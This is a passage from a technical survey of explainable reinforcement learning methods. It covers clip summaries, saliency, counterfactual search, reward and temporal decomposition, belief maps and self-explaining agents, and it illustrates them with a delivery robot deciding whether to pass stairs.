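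When Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to DQN agents in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, they changed the score to subtract the second-best Q-value instead of the worst (last column of the table). Amir and Amir's Pac-Man had at most four moves in any state, but the Atari version has nine actions, some of which overlap. An agent can often use "left" and "up-left" interchangeably, so it may hardly ever try one of them. The Q-value of a rarely tried action can be arbitrarily low, which makes the worst Q-value a poor basis for a score.

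The new score also changes which states count as important. The stairwells drop from first and second place to well below the lift, because waiting beside the stairs is almost as good as walking on. The score favours states with one clearly best action over states where one action would be a disaster and the others are safe. Overlapping actions can distort it too. If "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, the best two Q-values will be nearly equal even when it matters a lot that the agent turns left.

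Both scores depend on the agent's judgement. Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise situations that a person would consider important. A summary also leaves out how often each situation occurs, so a viewer can give too much weight to a rare event. HIGHLIGHTS can only select states that the agent reaches. A robot that always turns down at the junction never walks past the stairs in the upper corridor, so no summary of its behaviour would show them.

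Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, choose clips by several other criteria, including how often the agent visits a state, how certain it is of its action, and how a state's value compares with those of the states that can follow it. They also extract whole sequences in which the agent overcomes a difficulty and reaches a goal. The viewer still has to interpret the selected moments, and Sequeira and Gervasio do not claim that these moments are explanations in themselves.

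These methods need more access to the agent than their output suggests. Amir and Amir use the agent's policy, its Q-values and a simulator. Huber and colleagues worked from a recording of 10,000 steps per agent, which removes the need for further simulation but not for Q-values. Sequeira and Gervasio use value estimates and counts of how often each action led from one state to another. If the agent collects these counts while it learns, they preserve information about training that the finished policy lacks. This brings their method close to a built-in explanation, although it does not change how the agent learns.

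### Clips that answer a query

The designer's formula determines what the user sees in HIGHLIGHTS. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users describe the behaviour they want to watch. In an early pilot, participants could phrase their requests freely, but many, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too ambiguous for a formal search. The final version uses drop-down menus to let the user specify how a clip should start, how it should end and, if desired, what should change or stay the same in between.

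The assistant prepares for these queries by recording the agent in simulation. As with a policy graph, an expert writes predicates, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". The assistant then labels every recorded frame with the predicates that are true of it.

When the user submits a query, ASQ-IT translates it into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for statements about sequences. The language has the operators F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("in the next frame") and U ("until"), in addition to ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Suppose a user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, stop being behind a car at some point, and finish in lane 4. The formula is

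lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

For a clip of limited length, "eventually always in lane 4" simply means that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame. If the user wants the car to stay behind another car all the way, the formula becomes

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X (behind U lane-4)

The assistant turns the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one frame at a time and accepts a sequence if it satisfies the formula. For example, a user might ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, from a recording in which the car is in lanes 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive frames. One automaton reads forwards and stops at frame 6, where a matching clip can end. A second reads backwards from there and stops at frame 3, where the clip can start. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search continues from frame 7.

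This procedure reads the recording at most twice, so the search time grows in proportion to the recording's length. The number of states in the automaton, however, can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. The menus limit this growth by keeping formulas short, and they still allow 30,000 different queries in the driving example. Over ten test queries, the search took 0.19 seconds on average, while building the automaton took 1.16 seconds.

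ASQ-IT needs recordings and predicates but no Q-values, rewards or weights, so it counts as strictly black-box, although somebody must be able to run the agent or record it at length. Users can ask only for things the agent has done. One participant in the tests asked for clips ending in a particular lane to challenge the car to get there, but the system can only find recordings in which the car happened to end up in that lane. Like a policy graph, it cannot help a user who asks why the robot never goes up.

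### Clips of similar past decisions

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, presents the Dataset Similarity Explanation, which uses the situation that puzzles the user as a query. It searches a memory of the agent's past behaviour for similar decisions and shows videos of them. The method works with an agent that has already finished training and is meant to help the user picture what may follow from the present action. Towers also develops related methods that retrieve past skills, or stretches of behaviour such as a manoeuvre in a game.

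ProtoX also explains an action with earlier examples, but its examples are single scenes, while a video continues past the moment of decision. For the robot at the junction, the user could watch earlier trips through lower corridors and see that they end at the goal. This partly answers "why down?" by giving the action a purpose. The user would see the stairs only if the memory included trips through upper corridors.

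How useful the clips are depends on what "similar" means, and Ragodos and colleagues designed ProtoX on the view that visual likeness alone is not enough. Comparing pixels requires only the recordings, but it could match the junction with one that has the same walls and a much longer lower corridor. The clip would then give a wrong idea of what the robot expects. An assistant might find better matches by comparing how the agent's network represents the two states, but it would need access to the network.

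### Changing part of the input

Clips show the user what the agent did, but not which parts of the scene affected its choice. In perturbation saliency, the assistant tests this by hiding or blurring one region of the input, giving the altered input to the agent and measuring how much the output changes. It repeats the test across the whole image, then colours each region by the size of the change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues popularised this approach for Atari agents in 2018, using a blur because it removes the detail in a region without adding a conspicuous black patch. Sequeira and Gervasio note that the method takes a lot of computing, since the assistant has to test the whole image at every step.

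Greydanus and colleagues measured half the squared difference between the policy network's outputs before and after the blur. A measure of this kind, applied to Q-values, can highlight regions that don't affect the decision. If a region contains a bonus that the agent will collect whatever it does next, hiding the region lowers all the Q-values by the same amount. The measure is then large, even though the agent's preferences among actions haven't changed.

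SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), which Puri, Verma and colleagues introduced in *Explain Your Move* (2020), addresses this problem with two separate tests. It first converts the Q-values into probabilities:

P(*s*, *a*) = exp Q(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp Q(*s*, *b*)

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. Specificity is the drop in the probability of the chosen action when the assistant alters the state. We can write it as Δ*p*. A bonus that affects all actions equally has a specificity of zero.

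The second test, relevance, checks whether the alteration mainly concerns the chosen action or some other action. SARFA sets the chosen action aside, calculates probabilities for the remaining actions alone, and measures how far these have shifted. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and sets *K* = 1 / (1 + D). If the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, *K* is 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

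score = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

A region therefore needs both specificity and relevance to score highly. If Δ*p* is zero or negative, hiding the region did not weaken the agent's choice, so the region gets no score.

Suppose an agent has Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 for three actions and chooses the first. The table shows the effect of hiding three regions.

| Q-values after hiding the region | Half the squared change | Δ*p* | *K* | SARFA score |
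|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The squared change ranks the first region highest and the second lowest. SARFA reverses this order, giving the top score to the second region, which supports the chosen action and affects nothing else.

SARFA's treatment of the third region is more doubtful. Hiding the region makes the third action look attractive, so the region must contain the agent's reason for avoiding that action. SARFA lowers the region's score for this, but a user who asks "why not the third action?" needs to know about it. The stairs at the robot's junction would have the same role if they were in view, since hiding them would raise the value of going up and leave the value of going down unchanged. SARFA's relevance test therefore suits the question "why this action?" better than a contrastive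 question.

SARFA doesn't need the agent's weights or a simulator, but the assistant must be able to submit altered inputs and read a value for every action. Without these values, it could detect a change only when the agent switched to another action.

Other saliency methods use the network itself. Huber and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, so it needs all the weights. In their version, each neuron in the middle layers passes its whole share to its largest contributor, which keeps the map focused on a few areas. They overlaid the maps on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips so viewers could see both an important moment and the parts of the screen that affected the action. They also checked the method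 by randomising the network's layers one after another. The maps changed, but they reflected the last layers too weakly to distinguish one action from another. This is much the same weakness that SARFA's specificity test aims to correct.

### The smallest change that alters the action

A counterfactual state is a state as close as possible to the present one in which the agent would take a different action. It is more concrete than a saliency map, which marks a region but doesn't show what would have to be different there.

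For agents that see only pixels, researchers generate these states as images. Olson, Khanna and colleagues did this for Atari agents in 2021 with a generative model that uses the agent's internal representation of the screen, so their method needs access to the agent's network. GANterfactual-RL, which Huber, Demmler and colleagues published in 2023, needs only recorded screens and the actions the agent took. It groups the screens by action and learns to redraw a screen from one group so that it could belong to another. For example, to explain why the agent moved left instead of right, it redraws the current screen as one on which the agent would move right.

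GANterfactual-RL does this by training two networks against each other. A generator redraws the screen for a given target action, and a discriminator predicts whether the result is a real screen and which action's group it belongs to. The generator must also be able to turn its result back into the original screen, which discourages changes unrelated to the action.

The discriminator learns the groups from recordings, so it is in effect a surrogate for the agent and can be wrong. It may place a redrawn screen in the intended group even though the agent's action stays the same. The assistant can check this with one query, by giving the redrawn screen to the agent. Training encourages small changes but doesn't guarantee the smallest, so a smaller one may exist.

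Elashkin and Grumberg note that saliency maps can be unreliable. Their method STACHE, presented in December 2025, uses exact search to look for counterfactuals, without generated images. The user first divides a state into named factors. The distance between two states then grows by 1 for each unit of difference in a numerical factor, such as a coordinate, and by 1 for any difference in a categorical factor, such as a colour.

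STACHE starts from the state that needs explaining and checks which action the agent would take in every state at distance 1. Where the action stays the same, STACHE goes on to that state's neighbours. Where the action changes, it records a counterfactual and searches no further from that state. The connected set of states with the same action is the robustness region, and the closest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. If the region is too large to search completely, a shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the counterfactuals at the smallest distance.

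Suppose the robot's state includes two factors, whether the upper corridor has stairs and how long the lower corridor is. Suppose also that the robot has learned correct values for each combination. Without stairs, Q(up) rises from 6.39 to 8.10 and the robot goes up. If the lower corridor is one step longer, Q(down) falls from 6.56 to 5.90 and the robot also goes up. Both changes have a distance of 1, so STACHE returns both. If the lower corridor is shorter, the robot still goes down, so those states belong to the robustness region. This explanation comes closer to answering the user's question than a clip or a decision path, because it identifies the stairs and shows how slight the robot's preference is. It does not include the likelihood or severity of a fall.

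Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on a simulated taxi with 500 states. Each state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. When a fully trained DQN agent picks up a passenger, the robustness region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square or the passenger to another stop changes the action, as it should, since a pickup works only if the taxi and the passenger are in the same place. When the same agent drives south towards a passenger, the region contains 125 states. A half-trained agent in that situation wrongly drives north, and any single change to the state changes its action.

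A developer therefore has to know how much an action should depend on the details of the situation before using the region's size to find faults. In a second test, a PPO agent had to cross an empty room. At one position, its decision to move forward held in only two connected states. Elashkin and Grumberg treat this as a sign of brittleness, although the taxi's three-state region was a sign of precision.

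STACHE does not approximate the agent, so its results are exact for the factors the user has chosen. It needs no Q-values or simulator of what happens next. But the agent must always take the same action in the same state, and the assistant must be able to query it on states that may never occur in practice. States must also consist of discrete factors. If the factors were single pixels, the search would be huge and the smallest change might mean nothing to a person.

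Any method that changes only the present state can also miss the reason for an action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the causes of an agent's decision may lie in its past or its future. One of the paper's example explanations refers to an earlier state in which the agent picked up a blue key, and another refers to a distant goal. Redrawing the screen or changing a coordinate cannot directly show that earlier event or that goal.

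### Randomising the agent's actions

StateMask, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims to find the critical steps in an episode, those where the final outcome depends on the agent's choice. It changes the agent's actions rather than its input. It trains a second network, the mask, which receives the same state as the agent and at each step either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one.

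The mask is trained to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the expected total reward close to what the agent earns on its own. It therefore learns to randomise the action at steps where the choice hardly matters and to keep the agent's action where it does. After training, the importance of a step is measured by the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action there.

At the robot's junction, a random choice between up and down would reduce the expected reward only from 6.56 to about 6.48, so the mask could randomise the action there. Beside the stairs, a random choice between walking on (7.10) and turning into the stairwell (−10) would be worth −1.45 on average, so the mask would learn to leave the robot's action unchanged. HIGHLIGHTS also ranks the state beside the stairs as more important than the junction. But HIGHLIGHTS would rank states by the robot's Q-values even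 if those were wrong, whereas StateMask carries out the random actions and measures how much reward is lost.

Because the mask covers many steps together, the importance it assigns to a single step can be misleading. If the robot has two chances to turn out of a dangerous corridor, randomising one of them may do little harm because it can still take the other. Randomising both would do serious harm, so the mask has to leave at least one turn unrandomised, and the choice between them may be arbitrary. An operator who saw only one turn marked as critical could wrongly conclude that the other did not matter.

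StateMask works without access to the agent's Q-values or weights, but it needs the reward for each episode and a simulator in which it can override the agent many thousands of times. An owner could hardly train the mask on a physical robot, because the mask would have to try random actions beside the stairs to learn that they are harmful.

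## The case for building explanations in, and value estimates split into parts during training

The robot will have fallen on the stairs many times during training, and each fall brought a separate reward of −10. The main argument for built-in explanations, which Alabdulkarim and colleagues make, is that training produced this information and then discarded it. If the designer stores the falls separately while the robot learns, a user can learn about the stairs later without the robot falling again or the designer having to reconstruct the earlier falls.

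During training, the agent also tries actions that it later stops taking, so recordings of the finished agent don't show them. The robot explored both corridors before it settled on one, and it has a value estimate for each.

A built-in record can also reveal what an agent has learned wrongly. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulated games would show that it stopped early, but not why. A record kept during training showed that the agent overestimated its risk of going bust with the next card.

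Finally, an agent can use the stored parts to make its decisions. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) calls an explanation sound if its parts add up exactly to the difference between the Q-values of two actions. If the agent calculates its Q-values from those parts, the explanation cannot differ from how the agent decides, as a surrogate's can.

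To get these advantages, somebody has to control the training and decide what to record before any user has asked a question. An agent that already exists usually has to be retrained, and changing the training can make the agent worse. How serious these drawbacks are depends on what the designer chooses to keep.

### One value for each source of reward

Many reward functions are sums of several quantities. The reward for the agent that plays Dota 2, for example, combines more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth, but a standard agent receives only the total. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed passing the quantities to the agent separately. The agent learns a Q-value for each source of reward *c* and chooses the action with the highest sum:

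Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*)

For the robot, the value of going up splits into 7.29 for the goal and −0.90 for the stairs, and the value of going down splits into 6.56 for the goal and 0 for the stairs.

After each step, the agent updates every part with that part's own reward:

Q_c(*s*, *a*) ← Q_c(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r*_c + γ Q_c(*s′*, *a⁺*) − Q_c(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *a⁺* is the action with the highest total value in the next state, and every part must use the same *a⁺*. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), was meant to speed up learning and let each part use the next action that had the highest value for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequences in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. When their HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points, it walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure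 would have ended the episode at once, while walking into the wall seemed to keep both the treasure and the gold available. This was because the treasure part's value was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure next, and the gold part's value as if the agent would go for the gold.

Another variant, based on an algorithm called SARSA, learns the value of what the agent does during training, including its random exploratory steps. The robot's value for the stairs would then include falls caused by random steps, which the finished robot no longer takes. Reducing exploration would not solve this, because a contrastive explanation also needs accurate values for actions the agent does not prefer.

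Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their update, used with a table of values, makes each part converge to its correct value under the best policy. The proof does not extend to neural networks, so they tested a deep version of the update, a modified DQN. In Cliffworld, where they could calculate the correct parts exactly, the modified DQN's errors fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. In LunarLander, they split the reward into eight parts, including fuel, crashing and the angle of the craft. The modified DQN learned to land safely and consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse.

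To explain a choice, the assistant subtracts the parts of one action from those of the other. At the junction, going down is better by 0.90 on stairs and worse by 0.73 on the goal. With only two sources of reward, a user can read the whole list. For longer lists, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest reasons that decide the choice. Suppose a delivery robot prefers route A to route B for these reasons:

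| Source of reward | Advantage of route A |
|---|---|
| Keeping clear of people | +3.0 |
| Keeping clear of stairs | +2.0 |
| Noise | +0.5 |
| Delivery time | −2.5 |
| Battery use | −1.5 |
| Wear on the floor | −0.2 |

The disadvantages total 4.2. The assistant adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed this figure. People and stairs total 5.0, so these two reasons are enough to justify route A. The assistant then looks for the disadvantages that make both reasons necessary. Without stairs, the advantages would total 3.0, which is less than the 4.0 total for delivery time and battery use. The explanation therefore includes these four reasons and leaves out noise and floor wear.

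Reward decomposition sorts values by the source of the reward, which is not always the cause of the gain or loss. Without stairs, going up would be worth 8.10, so the stairs reduce its value by 1.71. Only 0.90 of this reduction appears under "stairs". The other 0.81 lowers the goal value, because a robot that falls never reaches the goal. A user who looked only at the stairs value would underestimate their effect by nearly half. The −0.90 could also mean either a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 points or a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100.

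The designer needs a reward that divides into parts with meaningful names. If a game rewards the agent only for winning, there is nothing to split. An agent with several explicit objectives already has these parts. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports that the few methods for explaining such agents mainly rely on reward decomposition or help users choose between policies, and objects that they do not show which behaviour produces a trade-off. For example, a simulated running robot may gain speed but waste energy by taking long leaps. TREX looks for such patterns from outside by grouping similar stretches of the agent's recorded behaviour, training copies of the agent with one group left out each time, and measuring how the return for each objective changes.

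### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train extra models, called influence predictors, alongside it. Each predictor learns how strongly one class of reward affects each state and action:

U_c(*s*, *a*) = |*r*_c| + γ max U_c(*s′*, *a′*)

The predictors learn from the agent's own transitions. For the stairs predictor, the training program replaces the −10 for a fall with +10 and sets all other rewards to zero. The result measures the strength of the stairs' influence, and the assistant uses the name of the class to determine whether that influence is good or bad. The predictors never choose actions, so they cannot lower the agent's performance. They work with any learning algorithm whose transitions the designer can record.

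When a user asks why the robot did not go up, the assistant simulates two routes. The robot follows its policy throughout the first, while in the second the assistant forces it to go up before it follows its policy. This requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment. The assistant then averages each predictor over the states along each route and drops any predictor whose two averages are similar.

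For the robot, the stairs predictor averages 0.63 on the upper route and 0.18 on the lower one, where all of the stairs' influence comes from the junction that both routes share. The goal predictor averages 8.46 and 8.34, a difference small enough to leave out. The assistant then fills in a sentence template with names and phrases the designer supplied, such as "stairs" and "fall down". The user learns that going up leads past the stairs and that "going down feels safer". The sentence mentions the hazard but omits that the upper route is shorter and how close the decision was.

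The update rule also limits how the influence values can be interpreted. As with the parts in HRA, each predictor's update uses the next action with the highest value for that predictor. For the stairs predictor, this is the action that leads to a fall. If the robot could turn into the stairwell from the upper corridor, the stairs influence of going up would rise from 0.90 to 9.00, even though the trained robot would never make that turn. The predictor therefore measures how easily the robot could reach the stairs, not how likely it is to fall down them. In the first of their two experiments, Alabdulkarim and colleagues strengthened this emphasis on closeness by using a discount factor of 0.5 for the predictors and 0.99 for the agent.

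That experiment used MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent had to reach a green square and avoid a dangerous object. To test faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the negative predictor's value from the positive predictor's value for each action. The agent chose the action with the highest result in 72% of cases. A classifier they trained to predict the agent's action from the predictors' values was right 76% of the time.

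Agreement was higher in states where at least one influence was strong. It reached 83% where a predictor exceeded 0.1, as one did in at least a fifth of the environment, and rose above 90% at higher thresholds. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that the agent rarely visits the less important states, so both it and the predictors are less accurate there. The predictors still fail to account for about a quarter of the agent's choices, but in a user study the explanations helped people predict its moves.

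The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent had to gather materials and make tools to mine a diamond. Fifteen predictors tracked events such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and losing health. In nine test runs on the same map, their combined value differed from the agent's own value estimate by 3.13% on average.

This is a much closer match, perhaps because these predictors used PPO and learned values from the agent's own choices, instead of each assuming that the next action would be the one with its own highest value. But the comparison uses only the total, so an error in one predictor can cancel an error in another. Users can learn more from how each predictor's value rises as the agent approaches an achievement and drops afterwards, because this shows the order of the agent's subgoals.

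With so many predictors, an average over a whole route would be hard to interpret. The Crafter version therefore covers only the action being explained and the next five steps, and reports the predictors that were strongest at one or more of those steps. If both options give the same list, it reports the three highest averages for each. Alabdulkarim and colleagues illustrate this kind of answer with a coffee-making robot that takes a cup from the cupboard instead of a nearby one because the nearby cup would need cleaning first.

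### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues keep a record of the states that the agent expects to visit. They prove that, in some tasks, nobody can work out these expectations from the finished Q-values, so the record has to grow during training. They call it a belief map and write it **H**. For every state and action, **H**(*s*, *a*) is a table with an entry for each state-action pair the agent might come to later. The entry is the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. The update has the same form as Q-learning:

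**H**(*s*, *a*) ← **H**(*s*, *a*) + α [ **1**(*s*, *a*) + γ **H**(*s′*, *a⁺*) − **H**(*s*, *a*) ]

The term **1**(*s*, *a*) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. It replaces the reward, so the map counts visits instead of adding up rewards as Q-learning does. The action *a⁺* is the one with the highest Q-value in the next state.

The method assumes that each state-action pair always brings the same reward, so in the robot example we need separate entries for falling and reaching the goal. We count each at the step where it happens. The map for going up then contains 0.09 for a fall and 0.729 for the goal, and the map for going down contains 0 and 0.656. Both maps also include the corridors along the way. Multiplying the fall and goal entries by their rewards, −10 and 10, and adding the results gives back the Q-values. Yau and colleagues similarly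 added states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing in blackjack.

A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if this multiplication gives the right Q-value for every state and action. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that if the map and the Q-values both start at zero, they remain consistent after every update. They are consistent at the start because both are zero. Each update mixes an old estimate with a new one, and uses the same learning rate, discount factor and next action for the map as for the Q-values, so if the two were consistent before the update, they are consistent after it.

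A wrong Q-value therefore always comes with a correspondingly wrong map. If the robot had learned to expect too many falls, its map would show the excess, and a developer could see why it avoided the upper corridor.

The theorem applies only to tables. A deep version trains a second network to output the map. Both networks start with random weights, so they do not match at the beginning and the induction has no first step. Starting both at zero would not be enough, because updating a neural network for one state also changes its outputs for others, and the two networks would change in different ways. Yau and colleagues still found the deep maps useful in practice, but they warn that a wrong map could lead someone to "correct" behaviour that needed no correction, or to blame the wrong party after an accident.

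Belief maps also support contrastive explanations. In the simulated taxi task, Yau and colleagues subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In one state, the difference revealed two equally good routes. In another, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi where it was.

The maps do not influence the agent's choices, so they leave its performance unchanged. They also need no named rewards. Their main drawback is size. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so an ordinary agent stores 3,000 Q-values, while a complete set of belief maps has 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems with states that are easy to picture. For larger problems, they suggest recording concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states.

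A belief map also leaves out timing. The robot's 0.09 for a fall could mean a 10% chance on the second step or a 14% chance on the fifth.

### Values split by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes temporal reward decomposition, which splits the Q-value by when each reward should arrive. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next *N* steps, plus a final value that combines all later rewards. These values add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as usual.

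Before discounting, the robot's list for going up is 0, −1, 9. The −1 comes from a 0.1 chance of losing 10 points, and the 9 from a 0.9 chance of gaining 10. The list for going down is 0, 0, 0, 0, 10. A user can see that the upper route reaches its reward two steps sooner but has an expected loss first. The lists don't show the stairs, and the −1 could equally be a certain loss of one point.

Towers and colleagues train the network by comparing the current state's list with the next state's. The first entry moves towards the reward the agent has just received, the second towards the discounted first entry of the next state's list, the third towards the discounted second entry, and so on. They also tried the standard DQN update on the sum alone, but the individual entries did not converge to the right values. Many different lists have the same sum, so an error in the sum does not show which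 entry is wrong.

For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps. With two steps per entry, the robot's discounted lists become −0.90, 7.29 for going up and 0, 0, 6.56 for going down. The network needs fewer outputs, but the user can no longer tell on which of the two steps a reward falls.

Towers and colleagues trained their agents from existing DQN agents for three Atari games, using QDagger, a procedure in which a new agent learns from a trained one. The new agent first trained on a million of the old agent's recorded steps, then played for another 4 million, with a penalty for departing from the old agent's choices. One training run took about seven hours on a single graphics processor. The table gives their reported scores for one setting, in which the agent predicts 25 steps ahead.

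| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The small gains may come from the additional training, but there is no sign that the longer output harmed performance. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second compared with 274. The retrained agent is a new agent whose Q-values are close to the original's but not identical, so its explanations are only indirect evidence about the original agent.

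The lists showed regularities that a single Q-value would hide. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often it can shoot. DQN limits rewards to between −1 and 1, so in games where the agent only gains points, each entry can also be read as the probability of a reward at that step. The agent's predictions were confident for its next two rewards but spread over several steps for later ones.

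In Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared the agent's predicted rewards for firing now and for doing nothing. The predictions differed only in that firing brought a reward sooner, evidently because the agent would fire a moment later if it did not fire at once. They also made saliency maps for individual predictions. In Breakout, the prediction for the next reward depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for the reward 40 steps away depended more on the remaining bricks.

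With these agents' discount factor of 0.99, a reward 40 steps away still counts for 67% of its value. In a game with a steady flow of rewards, about two thirds of the Q-value would therefore be in the final entry, where the agent's expectations remain combined in one number.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split values by time and by source together. They can also predict events, such as the probability of a fall at each step. For the robot, the undiscounted results would be:

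| Prediction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up: reward from the goal | 0 | 0 | 9 | – | – |
| Up: reward from the stairs | 0 | −1 | 0 | – | – |
| Up: probability of a fall | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | – | – |
| Down: reward from the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This is nearly a full answer to the user's question, since it includes the hazard, its probability and timing, and the length of both routes.

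Ruggeri and colleagues' method also works without access to the agent's training. It takes a finished policy and trains separate estimates for it, moving the prediction for a given number of steps ahead towards the next state's prediction for one step fewer. The data can come from a different policy, so it can include actions that the agent would not take. The method weakens the argument that a designer must collect the information during training.

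But the method estimates what will happen if the agent follows its policy, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Suppose the robot falls on one in ten upward trips but wrongly learned that it falls on one in five. Ruggeri and colleagues' method would still give one in ten, while a belief map would give one in five. An operator needs the true figure to know what the robot will do next, but a developer who wants to know why it avoids the upper corridor needs the mistaken one.

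### Values computed from named predictions

In reward decomposition, the designer can use only the parts that the reward function happens to contain. Lin and colleagues let the designer choose any features of the future that people understand, such as fuel use or time spent in a region. Their embedded self-prediction model first predicts the discounted total of each feature, written Q_F(*s*, *a*). A second network, C, then turns these predictions into a Q-value:

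Q(*s*, *a*) = C( Q_F(*s*, *a*) )

The agent can calculate the value of an action only from the predictions that the user sees, so it must base its preferences on them. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the sources of reward and C adds them up.

For the robot, a designer might choose the number of falls and the number of steps as features. With no discount on the features, the model would predict 0.1 falls and 2.9 steps for going up, and 0 falls and 5 steps for going down. The average for going up is 2.9 steps because a fall cuts some episodes short. C would have to turn these numbers into 6.39 and 6.56. The user would see the chance of a fall and the length of each route without having to work them out from points.

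The two networks learn from separate errors. The feature predictions move towards the features that the agent observes plus its discounted predictions for the next state. C moves towards the usual Q-learning target, and this update doesn't change the feature network. If it did, training could change the feature network's outputs to improve the Q-values, and the output labelled "number of falls" might no longer predict the number of falls.

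The design is circular, because the predictions describe the agent's policy and the policy depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version still converges to the best policy, and that its predictions come as close as desired to the correct ones. The proof requires features that contain enough information to determine the Q-values, and a target copy of the model that updates rarely enough.

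An explanation also has to show how much each feature contributed to a choice. If C is a weighted sum, the assistant multiplies the difference between the two actions in each feature by that feature's weight. If C is a more complex network, the assistant uses integrated gradients, a method from research on classifiers. This method averages the slope of C for each feature along a straight line from the predictions for one action to those for the other. The averages serve as the weights. In both cases, the contributions add up to the difference in Q-values. The assistant can then shorten the list of contributions to a minimal sufficient explanation.

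Lin and colleagues compared the model with ordinary DQN over ten training runs per task. Final performance did not differ significantly in LunarLander or in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II, the model did as well as DQN or better, and a version with 17 features won almost every game. A network of the same shape that had to pass everything through 17 unnamed numbers failed to learn, so the named features seem to have helped the agent learn in this game. A version with 131 features was less stable.

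Someone has to supply these features, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is controversial in deep learning. They reply that in many applications useful features already exist or can be defined with reasonable effort, and that without them users must interpret visual aids such as saliency maps for themselves. In their tests, they took most features from quantities the environments already calculated, such as the lander's speed or the damage to each base.

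The explanations also exposed faults in agents that performed well. One CartPole agent correctly moved away from the right-hand edge of the track, but when Lin and colleagues gave it the mirror-image situation, it moved towards failure at the left-hand edge. The explanation showed that the pole's angle had outweighed the danger of the edge, and they suggest that the agent had too little experience on the left side.

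In Tug of War, an agent lost its bottom base although it had enough money to defend it. The explanation showed that the agent correctly predicted a benefit from defending the bottom lane, but predicted a larger one from attacking in the top lane. It did not show why the agent misjudged this. Lin and colleagues found that the probable cause was its training, in which it had faced only one opponent and had never lost to that kind of attack.

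## Agents built so that their own decisions can be read

Unlike influence predictors and belief maps, the model that Lin and colleagues built produces an explanation from its input and uses it to choose an action, as do several other designs. A user can therefore test an explanation by changing it. For example, if the robot reports stairs in the upper corridor and the user changes the report to "no stairs", the robot should take that corridor.

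Unlike a separate record, these designs risk making the agent perform worse, because the designer has to restrict or retrain the part of the agent that makes the decisions.

### Causal Self-Talk

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) of DeepMind start from five requirements for a method that engineers would adopt. Its explanations should be grounded in terms people already understand. The method should be flexible enough to produce a table, a sentence or a graph, interfere as little as possible with the agent's training and performance, and work on larger networks without much extra human labour. Finally, it should be faithful. Their gold standard for faithfulness is a causal model of the agent, which people can check by changing part of it and watching what the agent does.

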